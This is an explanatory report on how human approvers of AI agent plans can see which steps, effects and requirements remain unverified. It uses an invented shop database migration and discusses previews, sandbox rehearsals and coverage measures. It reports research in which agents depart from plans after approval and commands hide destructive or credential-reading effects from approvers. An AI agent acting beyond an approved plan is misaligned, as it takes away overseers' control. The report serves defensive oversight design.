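# Showing human approvers which parts of an AI agent's plan have not been verified

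## What is the unverified part of an agent's plan?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks through actions such as editing files, running commands, changing databases and sending messages. Before an agent does something that matters, it often presents a plan and waits for a person to approve it. By then, a person or program has usually checked part of the plan. The unverified part consists of the steps, effects, conditions and requirements that have not been checked, or whose checks were inconclusive. A person who approves the plan accepts the unverified part too.

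### Agents, plans and approval

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" instead of following a fixed script. In its example, an agent submits expenses from photos of business trip receipts. The agent plans the steps (transcribe each photo, find the amount and the vendor, file the claim), carries them out, observes the results and adjusts. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy before trying again.

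A plan is the list of actions an agent intends to take. Each action has effects, which are the changes or disclosures it causes, such as a deleted file, a sent message or a network connection. Agents need more supervision than chatbots because of these effects. As Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt*, a reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer and nothing else has changed, but a deleted record or a completed payment persists whatever the agent does next.

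At the approval step, the agent stops and an approver decides whether the proposed actions may go ahead. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, this happens before most actions that edit files, run system commands or reach the network. A task with dozens of actions produces dozens of prompts, so Anthropic added a plan mode, in which the approver judges the whole plan before the agent edits anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, the approver can then approve the plan and let an automated approver (a second model) review the actions that follow, approve the plan but review each edit personally, or send the agent back to planning. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement for xAI's agent. An approver who doubts two of a plan's twelve steps can edit the plan or return it, but approving the plan approves all twelve steps.

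Public guidance also moves away from human approval of every action. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management* (2026) calls this impossible once chains of actions grow long, and instead places human decisions at set points. It cites four triggers from a framework by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA): high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. IMDA itself gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples of what should require human approval.

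A check is any procedure that examines part of a plan before approval, such as reading the text of a command, running a test or constructing a mathematical proof. A dry run is also a check, and it computes what an action would change without making the change. A rehearsal is a check that runs the action in a copy of the system that the agent can discard afterwards.

These procedures seldom cover the whole plan because copying a live system takes time and money, and the agent may lack the access that a check needs. Later steps may also depend on results that do not exist yet, and Anthropic notes that an agent often encounters things its plan did not cover. Irreversible actions, which the guidance singles out for approval, are among the hardest to test. For example, fully testing a mass email would require sending it.

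### An invented example

This report uses one invented example from here on. An online shop wants to move its customer records to a new database and gives the job to an agent. On Monday the agent copies the shop's system and rehearses eight steps on the copy without a fault. For two more steps, it checks only the text of the commands and finds nothing wrong. On Thursday it presents twelve steps to the shop's manager, who is the approver.

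| Step | Action | Check before approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the website from changing customer records | Rehearsal, no fault |
| 2 | Export the records from the old database | Rehearsal, no fault |
| 3 | Create the tables in the new database | Rehearsal, no fault |
| 4 | Load the records into the new database | Rehearsal, no fault |
| 5 | Compare the number of records in the two databases | Rehearsal, no fault |
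| 6 | Build the search indexes | Rehearsal, no fault |
| 7 | Copy the staff accounts and their permissions | Rehearsal, no fault |
| 8 | Connect the website to the new database | Rehearsal, no fault |
| 9 | Switch the nightly backup to the new database | Command text only |
| 10 | Open the firewall to the shop's delivery company | Command text only |
| 11 | Email 40,000 customers about the change | None |
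| 12 | Delete the old database | None |

The plan also contains a repair script, separate from the twelve steps, that deletes and reloads records. It runs only if step 5 finds different numbers in the two databases. The numbers matched in the rehearsal, so the script never ran.

### Five kinds of gap

The easiest gap to find is a step that nobody checked. Here those steps are the email and the deletion, which are also the two actions the shop cannot undo. A list of the plan's steps with the checks beside them is enough to reveal this gap.

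Effects that a check could not detect are harder to notice, because the step is marked as passed. Suppose a marketing service watches the new database and sends a welcome voucher to every customer who appears there. The copy used in the rehearsal was not connected to that service, so step 4 only loaded the records. On the live system, it will also trigger a voucher for every existing customer. The same weakness is broader in steps 9 and 10, because the text of a command shows what the agent intends to run but much less of what the backup server or the firewall will do in response. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate browsers, desktops and terminals, treats this as a general feature of such work, in which relevant facts about the system can be hidden or delayed, and some become visible only after a tool call has succeeded.

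Monday's rehearsal did not test the repair script, which runs only when the numbers differ. If an employee adds a record by hand during the live export, the numbers will differ, and the script, which deletes records, will run for the first time on the shop's real data. Repeating the rehearsal would not help, because the numbers would match again. To test the script, somebody has to create a mismatch on purpose, for instance by removing a row from the copy.

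Results can also go out of date. On Wednesday, after the rehearsal and before the approval, one of the shop's developers adds a column for delivery notes to the old database. Step 3 now creates tables that have no place for those notes. The rehearsal's result was correct on Monday, but nobody has checked the plan against Thursday's database. Engineers call this a time-of-check/time-of-use failure. Chen and colleagues observe that even a short delay between looking at a screen and clicking on it can be enough to cause one.

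The last kind is a requirement nobody wrote down. Some customers had asked the shop to erase their details. The staff hid those records and meant to leave them behind at the next move, but nobody told the agent. The agent copies every record, including the hidden ones, and step 5 passes because the record counts match. It would have failed if the agent had left out the hidden records, as the shop wanted. Someone who remembers the customers' requests can catch this error, but rehearsing the same plan again can't reveal it.

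Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "specification gap" more narrowly, for a tool call that lacks information the tool requires. Their example is a request to give Sarah a bonus without specifying which Sarah, how much or why. A program can detect this kind of gap by checking for empty fields in a payroll form, but it has no comparable form listing what the shop forgot to mention.

Gaps also accumulate over a plan because, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian explain, later steps build on an agent's earlier unverified assumptions. In the shop's plan, deleting the old database does little harm if the new one is complete and the nightly backup works. But the missing column casts doubt on whether the new database is complete, and the only evidence that the backup works is the text of a command.

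### Four outcomes of a check

Any single item, such as a step or a rule, can be in one of four states: checked and passed, checked and failed, checked without a result, or not checked. Standards bodies' formats for test results use much the same division. The *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, from the web standards consortium W3C, deals mainly with tests of whether websites are accessible to disabled people. The *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers checklists for configuring computer systems.

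| State | W3C's value | NIST's values | In the shop's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and passed | passed | pass | Creating the tables, on Monday's copy |
| Checked and failed | failed | fail | None so far |
| Checked without a result | cannot tell | error, unknown | None so far |
| Not checked | untested | notchecked, notselected | The email and the deletion |

Both formats also have a value for a test that does not apply, such as one for a feature the system lacks. Such a test gives no information about the item, so the item keeps whatever state other checks gave it.

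A check can end without a result in several ways. NIST uses "error" when a tool could not finish the check, perhaps because it lacked the necessary privileges. If the agent had tried a dry run of the firewall change and the firewall had rejected its login, the outcome would be "error". "Unknown" covers other problems, such as output that the tool could not interpret.

A tool may also work as designed without settling whether the code follows a rule. OASIS's *Change draft for #317* (2019), a standards committee's discussion of a file format for code analysis tools, separates two such results. It reserves the value "open" for tools that work by proof, to show that the tool detected no violation but could not prove there was none. The value "review" is for rules that a tool cannot judge, such as whether a web page relies on colour alone to mark important information. After "open", the user should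 supply further assertions so that the tool can complete its proof, while after "review" a person has to look at the code.

The phrase "no problem found" hides these distinctions because it means only that nobody noticed a failure. It is true of step 3, which passed its rehearsal, and of the email, which nobody checked. It would also be true of a dry run that stopped at the login, provided that whoever wrote the summary counted only detected faults. The summary "12 steps, 0 problems found" would be accurate for the shop's plan, and it would still be accurate if the agent had rehearsed nothing.

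NIST's format contains a partial safeguard. The results must include one entry for every rule selected for the assessment, so a rule that the tool skipped appears as skipped. The safeguard doesn't cover requirements that nobody listed, such as the shop's promise about erased customers.

Anthropic chose a stricter rule for one kind of missing result in Claude Code. If the program sends an action to a server for review and gets no verdict, for instance because the check timed out, it denies the action.

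Even a step with a genuine pass can be partly unverified, because "passed" on its own gives only the outcome. In W3C's vocabulary, a test result belongs to a statement that also records who or what ran the test, what they tested, and the criterion they used. At step 5, the agent compared two databases in Monday's copy, and they passed because they had the same number of records. Because the test ran on a copy, it could have missed effects on the live system and changes made since Monday. An equal number of records is also a weaker criterion than equal contents, and it conflicts with what the shop wanted. At steps 9 and 10, the text of the commands was checked and passed, but their effects were not checked.

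### Measuring the gap and showing it

The manager's decision on Thursday depends on two problems that need separate answers. The first is measuring how much of the plan is unverified and how much harm that part could do. The agent rehearsed eight of the twelve steps, but the count rises to ten if reading the command text qualifies as a check. The figure also depends on the denominator, the full set of items counted. Including the repair script raises the total to thirteen, and the vouchers and hidden records appear on no list. A count also gives a search index the same weight as the deletion of a database.

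The other problem is presentation. A manager with a minute to spare could reasonably approve this plan after reading "eight of twelve steps rehearsed without a fault" and refuse it after reading "nobody has examined the email to 40,000 customers or the deletion of the old database", though both statements are true. Better measurement would not settle which one to show. If the agent had left the repair script out of its count, a clearer screen would not help either.

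## Why do previews and test runs leave some effects out?

A preview shows only the effects that it computes or records, and common kinds of preview vary widely in how much they cover. A plan in prose describes what the agent intends to do. The text of a command shows which program will start, and a dry run compares the current state of a system with the intended one. A prediction can also take into account the scripts that a command calls. A rehearsal shows the most, because it runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and records what happens. Even a perfect rehearsal can miss effects if the agent later departs from the plan that the approver read.

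### The plan in prose

A written plan rests partly on what the agent has read and partly on guesses, and it seldom marks which parts are guesses. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for them. One described a plan that relied on a software dependency that could never have worked, because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The shop's promise to its erased customers is a constraint of this kind.

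The practitioners often used a plan to check whether the agent had understood the request, and prose suits that purpose. The shop's manager would notice at once if the agent meant to move the supplier records instead of the customer records. But "open the firewall to the delivery company" could describe a command that allows one type of connection or one that allows every type, and the manager can't tell from the sentence which one the agent wrote.

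### The text of a command

Command text is more exact, and for some actions it is nearly complete. For example, a file edit contains the new content. But a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) often only names a program, whose behaviour depends on files elsewhere.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program looks up what "clean" does in a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace, "clean" deletes only the build folder, which the next build will recreate. In another, it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. The command is the same in both, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

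*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two actions look identical in everything an approver can consult but call for different decisions, no decision rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee the right decision in both cases.

The researchers also measured how often approval records omit effects of ordinary developer tools. An approval record is what a system stores about an action at the time of the decision, such as the command and any effects listed with it. They compared 111 records with traces, which are machine records of what then happened. They sorted effects into six classes: starting a process, changing a file, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container (an isolated package of software), and calling a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A record had a gap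 if the trace contained a class of effect that the record lacked.

The gaps were counted three times. The first count used only the effects stated in the record. The second added general knowledge of what such commands do, and the third added the project's own metadata, meaning configuration files and scripts that someone could have inspected before approving.

| Type of run | Records | Gaps, stated effects only | Gaps, with knowledge of the command | Gaps, with project metadata |
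|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases for individual mechanisms | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Test cases repeated across agent products | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

One of the public projects was Vite, a tool for building websites. An agent asked for approval to install the packages Vite needs, and the researchers coded the record as showing only that a process would start. The package manager then ran a follow-up script and wrote a file. Most developers know that installing packages writes files, so the count of 40 reflects what the records leave out more than what would surprise an informed reader. The count of 17 comes closer to measuring what would surprise that reader.

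Two of those 17 records came from calls to a documentation tool through MCP. The records named the tool, but the calls also contacted a remote server. This contact was evident from a 123-byte configuration file but not from general knowledge of tool calls.

These counts don't give a rate for everyday commands. The researchers picked the public projects because their files contained mechanisms that set off further actions. The six classes are also coarse. "Changes a file" covers both writing a temporary file and overwriting a customer database, so a record with no gaps can still leave out the fact that matters to the approver.

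### Dry runs

HashiCorp's program Terraform sets up servers, databases and networks from a written description of what should exist. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform's dry run reads the current state of those resources, compares it with the description, and lists the changes that would make the two match.

A preview cannot show values that do not exist yet. For example, a cloud service may generate a server's identifier only when it creates the server. According to HashiCorp's *References to Named Values*, Terraform puts a placeholder where such a value would go and displays it as "(known after apply)", where "apply" means carrying out the plan. Any value that Terraform computes from an unknown value is also unknown, and a lookup that depends on one has to wait until the plan runs. Terraform's design document requires the plug-ins that connect it to each service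 to mark any value they cannot predict.

Suppose the shop's plan also created a new server for the database. A Terraform preview would show the server's address as "(known after apply)", both in the server's own entry and in any firewall rule that used the address. The manager would see that the plan included the rule but that its target address was not yet known. This label is useful because it appears exactly where the information is missing.

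Even with this marking, Terraform may not detect that an unknown value is unsuitable until the plan is already running. The preview can also include too much. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes updates that appear in a preview but never take place. If a lookup depends on a resource that is about to change, Terraform marks everything that uses the lookup as a possible change, because the lookup's result is not yet available.

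A more serious gap comes from provisioners, which are scripts that a user attaches to a resource for Terraform to run. HashiCorp said in older documentation that Terraform cannot model their actions as part of a plan, because a script can in principle do anything, and it still warns in the current documentation that Terraform cannot predictably model them. If the shop had put the deletion of the old database into such a script, the preview would not have included the deletion.

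Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, has a dry run called what-if, which labels each resource by type of change. Microsoft's reference page *Deployments* defines "Ignore" as a resource that exists, is missing from the new description, and will stay as it is. A separate Microsoft guide describes a second use of the label. What-if works through nested templates (descriptions that contain other descriptions) until it reaches 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, then labels all remaining resources "Ignore". An approver who sees the label cannot tell whether what-if found that the resource would stay the same or stopped before examining it.

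| Label in the preview | Tool | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (known after apply) | Terraform | The value does not exist until the change happens |
| Deploy | Azure what-if | Azure will deploy the resource again, and its properties may or may not change |
| Unsupported | Azure what-if | What-if cannot assess this resource |
| Ignore | Azure what-if | The resource will stay as it is, or what-if reached a limit first |

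Both tools compare descriptions of resources, so neither computes how an outside system will react. Neither preview would show the marketing service sending vouchers to new customers unless somebody had modelled that behaviour. A preview can also become outdated, and HashiCorp advises users to recheck the final plan before applying it.

### Effects predicted in advance

A prediction can cover commands that have no dry run. Wu and colleagues had a language model predict a proposed command's effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep. The model could read at most 16 files and 32 kilobytes, and could not read compiled programs.

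The test used 102 dangerous tasks. In each, a user asks for something ordinary, such as deploying a project with a tool that the project supplies. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. Each dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool does only its job. A language model acted as the approver and decided whether each command could run.

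| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects observed in a sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observation did. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks, and each system ran each task once, so the difference may be due to chance. But predictions did not reduce needless blocking. Wu and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether a predicted effect is real. Unreadable code explains only part of the needless blocking. With predictions, the approver blocked every harmless twin whose tool was a compiled program, but it also blocked 46% of those whose tool was a short, readable script.

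Zhang and colleagues predicted effects without a language model, using a program that applies fixed rules to a project's configuration files and scripts. They chose one workflow from each of 18 public projects and froze the rules and predictions before running anything. One workflow failed during setup. On the other 17, the predictions included on average 92.6% of the classes of effect that occurred, compared with 77.0% for rules that used only the command. Precision was 94.1% for both methods, so few of the predicted classes failed to occur. The command-only rules missed ten effects, and the program missed three.

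The improvement brought many more interruptions. The researchers paired the predictions with a policy that triggered an extra approval request whenever the metadata showed an added effect, a warning or a mechanism that sets off further actions. The policy triggered a request in 17 of the 18 workflows, including eight of the nine low-risk controls. In nine of the 17 workflows that ran, it triggered a request even though no class of effect occurred beyond those already in the command-only record.

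A stricter rule, which limited requests to added effects and warnings, reduced them to seven of 18. But it produced no request in two of the seven cases in which the command-only record had missed an effect. Zhang and colleagues tried this rule afterwards on the same data, so it still needs a test on new workflows.

### Rehearsals in a sandbox

A rehearsal replaces the prediction with a record of what the command did. The system that Wu and colleagues built for this purpose, Caper, handles each shell command as follows:

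1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command in that container with the network switched off. It records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start a process or make a connection. The agent does not see the output yet.
3. It condenses this trace into a short effects report.
4. An automated approver compares the report with the user's request. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way.

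The reports would show that `make clean` deletes the build folder in one workspace and the source code and project history in the other. The approver could then tell the two cases apart without opening either Makefile.

Caper also avoids a weakness of the shop's Monday rehearsal, after which the agent would run every step again on a live system that has since changed. Caper runs an allowed command only once and keeps the result, so the approver judges the state that will remain.

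Step 3 has to condense the trace because the raw version is too long to read. In one of the researchers' test suites, the median trace was 62.5 kilobytes and the median report was 0.9 kilobytes. The report keeps lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network, output that the user would see, and reads of passwords and other credentials. For small text files, it also includes the changed lines. When the researchers removed these lines, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file whose size had changed.

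One recorded command ran a script that was supposed to check a project's software dependencies. According to the report, the script read a credentials file and then tried to reach outside addresses, and the approver blocked it. The text of the command gave no sign of either action.

Because condensing leaves events out, each report also includes counts, by category, of the events Caper observed, included and omitted. It also shows whether the command finished, whether any network replies were simulated, and what remains uncertain. Caper keeps these entries even when it has to cut other details to stay within its eight-kilobyte limit. An approver who reads that Caper observed 300 file events and included 40 knows that 260 are missing from the report, though not what they were. The counts cover only what the trace recorded, so an effect on a server outside the container isn't counted, even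 as omitted.

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to a specific harm such as a leaked password, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with the other systems. On the 102 dangerous tasks with hidden effects, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked one of the 102 harmless counterparts to these tasks.

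The 35.3% figure is for YoloFS, which also detects file changes but reports them to the agent after the command has finished, so the agent has to undo any damage. In 36 of the 102 runs the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. Recording an effect is therefore of limited use unless someone other than the agent judges it before it becomes permanent.

Caper's advantage comes partly from the choice of tests. In all 102 dangerous tasks, the harm is a deleted or overwritten local file, which comparing the container before and after detects well. On the SABER tasks that involve destroyed data, Caper did no better than the automated approver in Claude Code. Harm occurred in 14.3% of those tasks with Caper and 13.0% with Claude Code's approver. Even when a report shows that records have disappeared, the approver still has to judge whether the user wanted that. Caper's approver is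 a language model, which can misread a report, and the experiments included no human approvers. The agent also safely completed fewer of the SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval at all (57.4%).

The largest gap is in what happens outside the container. With the network off, Caper records that a command tried to connect and where, but not what the other computer would have done. A rehearsal of the shop's email step would show an attempt to reach the mail server, but not 40,000 customers receiving a message or how they reacted. If the email program stopped at the failed connection, its later actions would never run and would be missing from the trace.

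Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a stand-in server that returns placeholder replies. The command can then continue, but its next steps may depend on replies that didn't come from a real system. Allowing real network access would be worse for this purpose, since the emails would go out before the approver had decided.

A report also describes only one run, and a tool whose behaviour depends on the time, on chance or on its surroundings may act differently on the next run. The shop's repair script is an example, because the record counts happened to match on Monday. The next section, on test coverage, discusses whether one run exercises enough of a program.

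### Plans that change in execution

All of these previews cover actions the agent has proposed. If the agent then skips, reorders or adds steps, the checks apply to a plan it did not carry out.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents based on three language models write a plan and then work through a task. The plan stayed in the agents' instructions, but they chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, and nothing forced them to follow the plan. A program then counted a plan as followed if the agent had carried out, in the declared order, all the steps that the program could match to actions, even if the agent took extra actions in between.

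The agents kept between 12% and 45% of their plans, depending on the model and the tasks, on three of the four sets of tasks (simulated household chores, website use and software repair). On the fourth, which also involved websites, they kept between 42% and 68%. They kept longer plans less often. In the household simulation, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. For plans of more than ten steps (the shop's has twelve), no model kept more than a third on any set of tasks, though some of these figures are based on few plans.

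These percentages depend on what counts as keeping a plan, and people disagree about that. Two human judges independently assessed 100 runs from the household simulation and agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program agreed with each judge about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

One run shows why it is hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. The plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa and then fetch a second one. The agent went to the sofa before it had found any pillow, tried to take two pillows in a row from an armchair, and later returned for the second. Whether this counts as a departure from the plan depends on how strict the reader is, because the agent did go through all the planned work. The exact rates from Oota and colleagues are therefore less certain than the finding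 that agents often depart from their plans.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined plans that people had written for programming agents. Felder and colleagues cite its analysis of 16,991 runs, but the version presented in October 2026 covers 21,120 runs with four language models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch.

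The researchers scored each run on three measures: the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, the share that first appeared in the right order, and a value that falls below 1 when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan does not mention. The overall score is the cube root of their product. If an agent finds the code, patches it and stops, it has carried out half of the phases, half of the plan is in order, and it has added nothing. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63, which is a fairly mild penalty for leaving the patch untested.

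The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small carried out the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up in the model's working text. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures and raised the success rate, which fits this explanation.

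Some departures from the plan are improvements. Two of the models often ran the project's existing tests, a step that was not in the plan but helps catch faulty patches. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports drift in 78% and 86% of ordinary runs on two sets of programming tasks, but when its steered agents succeeded, their steps outside the plan appeared productive. Even a helpful departure is a problem for the approver. If the shop's agent sensibly adds a step to copy the missing column of delivery notes, the manager has not approved that step and Monday's rehearsal did not include it.

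None of these experiments involved a person who had approved the plan, and an agent might behave differently if its instructions forbade it to go beyond an approved list. A firmer solution is to have a program control the order of work instead of the agent. Oota and colleagues also built programs that do this, including one that gives the agent the steps of a fixed plan one at a time. This preserves the order but doesn't ensure that the agent finishes. Within a limited number of actions, that program completed the whole plan in only 54% to 73% of the household tasks, depending on the model. If the shop's migration stopped early, after step 8, the website would be running on the new database while the nightly backup still copied the old one.

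## How can the covered share of a plan be measured?

Coverage is the number of items a check has exercised divided by the total number of items counted. The shop's plan has a coverage of 83%, 67%, 50% or 0%, depending on what the manager counts.

| Items in the denominator | An item counts as covered if | Count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | Any check examined the step | 10 of 12 | 83% |
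| All steps | The agent rehearsed the step | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Outcomes of step 5 (the numbers match, or they differ) | The outcome occurred in the rehearsal | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Steps that the shop cannot undo | Any check examined the step | 0 of 2 | 0% |

All four figures are correct, but they can also change with how the agent divides its work into steps. If the agent had listed loading the records as forty steps, one for each table, and rehearsed them all, coverage would rise from 8 of 12 to 47 of 51, or 92%, although the work would be the same and nobody would have checked the email. Adding the repair script to the original list lowers coverage to 8 of 13, or 62%. A more complete list can therefore make the same plan look worse, and two coverage figures are comparable only if both lists were drawn up by the same rule.

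### When is a set of tests sufficient?

Software testers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They use the term "adequacy criterion" for a rule that determines whether a set of tests is sufficient. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes two forms, a stopping rule and a measurement. Both take a program, its specification and a set of tests, but a stopping rule returns true or false, while a measurement returns a number between 0 and 1. Setting a threshold, such as covering 80% of the program's lines, turns a measurement into a stopping rule. The shop has not chosen a threshold, so its coverage of 67% cannot yet be judged sufficient or insufficient.

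In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that tests can show the absence of errors if the criterion used to select them is reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if all test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies it can reveal the error. If a program passes one test set that satisfies such a criterion, it would pass all the others too, because the criterion is reliable. Because the criterion is also valid, an error would have made at least one of those test sets fail, so the program has no errors.

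The shop's criterion was to run the steps once on a copy. If the plan's only fault were in the repair script, this criterion would be unreliable, because a rehearsal would pass if the numbers matched and fail if they differed. If the only fault were the unwanted vouchers, the criterion would be reliable but not valid, because every rehearsal would pass despite the fault.

According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. Goodenough and Gerhart had shown by example that running every statement or every path in a program is usually not enough. Later researchers therefore looked for criteria that testers could apply in practice, even though these lacked the guarantee.

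*Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) sets out eight axioms that any criterion based on a program's code should satisfy. Four have direct counterparts in the shop's plan.

| Axiom | Meaning | In the shop's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every program has some adequate set of tests | "Test every step fully before approval" breaks this axiom, because fully testing the email means sending it |
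| Inadequate empty set | Running no tests is never adequate | The email and the deletion had no tests, so nobody can call them adequately tested |
| Antidecomposition | Adequate tests of a whole may be inadequate for one of its parts | The rehearsal went through step 5 but never ran the repair script |
| Anticomposition | Adequate tests of the parts may be inadequate for the whole | The backup and the deletion may each work alone, but deleting the old database before the first new backup leaves a single copy |

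Weyuker's example of antidecomposition is a sorting routine inside a larger program that always passes it data already in order. Someone can test the larger program thoroughly and still learn little about whether the routine can sort.

Some of the most common criteria fail the applicability axiom. Suppose a set of tests runs 80% of a program's branches, which are the alternative routes at each decision. The other 20% may need more tests, or no input may be able to reach them. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart for every program. Testers can leave unreachable branches out of the total, but Zhu and colleagues point out that testers may then be unable to decide whether a set of tests satisfies the criterion.

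Only two of the five criteria that Weyuker examined satisfied all eight axioms. Branch coverage failed the applicability, antidecomposition and anticomposition axioms. A follow-up paper, *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, added axioms to rule out more unsuitable criteria.

Weyuker also argued that adequacy should not depend on whether the tests pass. Adding a test to an adequate set should leave the set adequate. If adequacy also required every test to pass, no faulty program could count as adequately tested, because adding a test that fails would make the set inadequate. Coverage measures likewise count a failed check as covered. A plan could have full coverage and twelve failures, so the manager needs the results as well as the percentage.

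### Statements, branches and conditions

A few lines of code show how the common criteria differ. Suppose the shop's developers want the repair script to run if the record counts differ or if the database reported an error while loading:

```
1  if old_count != new_count or load_error:
2      repair_records()
3  build_indexes()
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred, and here there are two, since the script either runs or does not. Condition coverage is measured on the parts of the decision, which here are whether the counts differ and whether there was a load error. Each part must be true at least once and false at least once, which makes four items. The table is based on the assumption that the program evaluates both parts every time.

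| Tests | Statements | Branches | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts match, no error (Monday's rehearsal) | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Counts differ, no error | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Counts differ, no error; then counts match, error | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| All four combinations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single test with differing counts runs every line, so its statement coverage is 100%. But it leaves out the case where the counts match, which is what the shop expects on the day. Branch coverage is stricter, because covering every branch also covers every statement.

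The third row shows that full condition coverage can still miss a branch. Each part of the condition has been both true and false, but the repair script ran in both tests. A stricter criterion, multiple condition coverage, requires testing every combination of true and false values for the parts. It needs four tests here and 1,024 for a condition with ten parts. Path coverage requires testing every route from the start of a program to its end, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many.

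None of these criteria would reveal the missing column for delivery notes or the erased customers, because they are based only on what the code contains. They also don't measure whether the code did the right thing. If the repair script ran and restored the wrong records, line 2 would still count as covered.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each. The tester runs the same tests on the original and on every mutant. The tests detect a mutant if at least one test gives a different output on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, excluding mutants that behave exactly like the original.

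Take the simpler version of the shop's code, in which the script runs only if `old_count != new_count`. A tool could replace the comparison in three ways:

| Planted fault | When the script now runs | Monday's rehearsal | Rehearsal plus a test with one record missing from the new database |
|---|---|---|---|
| `==` | The counts match | Detected | Detected |
| `<` | The new database has more records | Missed | Detected |
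| `>` | The new database has fewer records | Missed | Missed |
| Mutation score | | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The two tests together cover both branches, but they miss one of the three faults. A third test with an extra record in the new database would detect it.

The shop could use the same method on its plan without changing any code. Someone could swap the addresses of a hundred customers in the copy and see whether step 5 raises an alarm. It would not, because the number of records would stay the same. This test takes little effort and would show that step 5 is a weak check even though it passed.

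The denominator of a mutation score is also hard to settle. It depends on which faults the tool plants, and someone has to identify the surviving mutants that behave like the original so they can be excluded. A tool that changes comparisons in the agent's script also won't plant faults in the marketing service.

### Coverage measures for agents

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that, as of August 2026, there was no widely accepted standard for deciding whether an agent had been tested enough. They argue that code coverage misses much of what matters in an agent, such as its choice of tools, its use of memory and its effects on other systems. Practitioners instead judge each project separately, for instance by testing unusual cases, sampling past runs or setting an acceptable failure rate. Huo and colleagues add that testing a situation once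 may not be enough, because an agent can behave differently the next time.

Several researchers proposed measures in 2026, each with a different denominator. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines five measures. The values below are for an invented set of test runs.

| Dimension | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used ÷ tools available | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Decision paths | Different sequences of actions and tools observed ÷ estimated total | 10 ÷ 14 = 0.71 |
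| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different states observed and λ the number expected | n = 50, λ = 50: 0.63 |
| Boundaries | Extreme input values tried ÷ extreme input values listed | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 |
| Models | Language models tested ÷ language models the agent should support | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |

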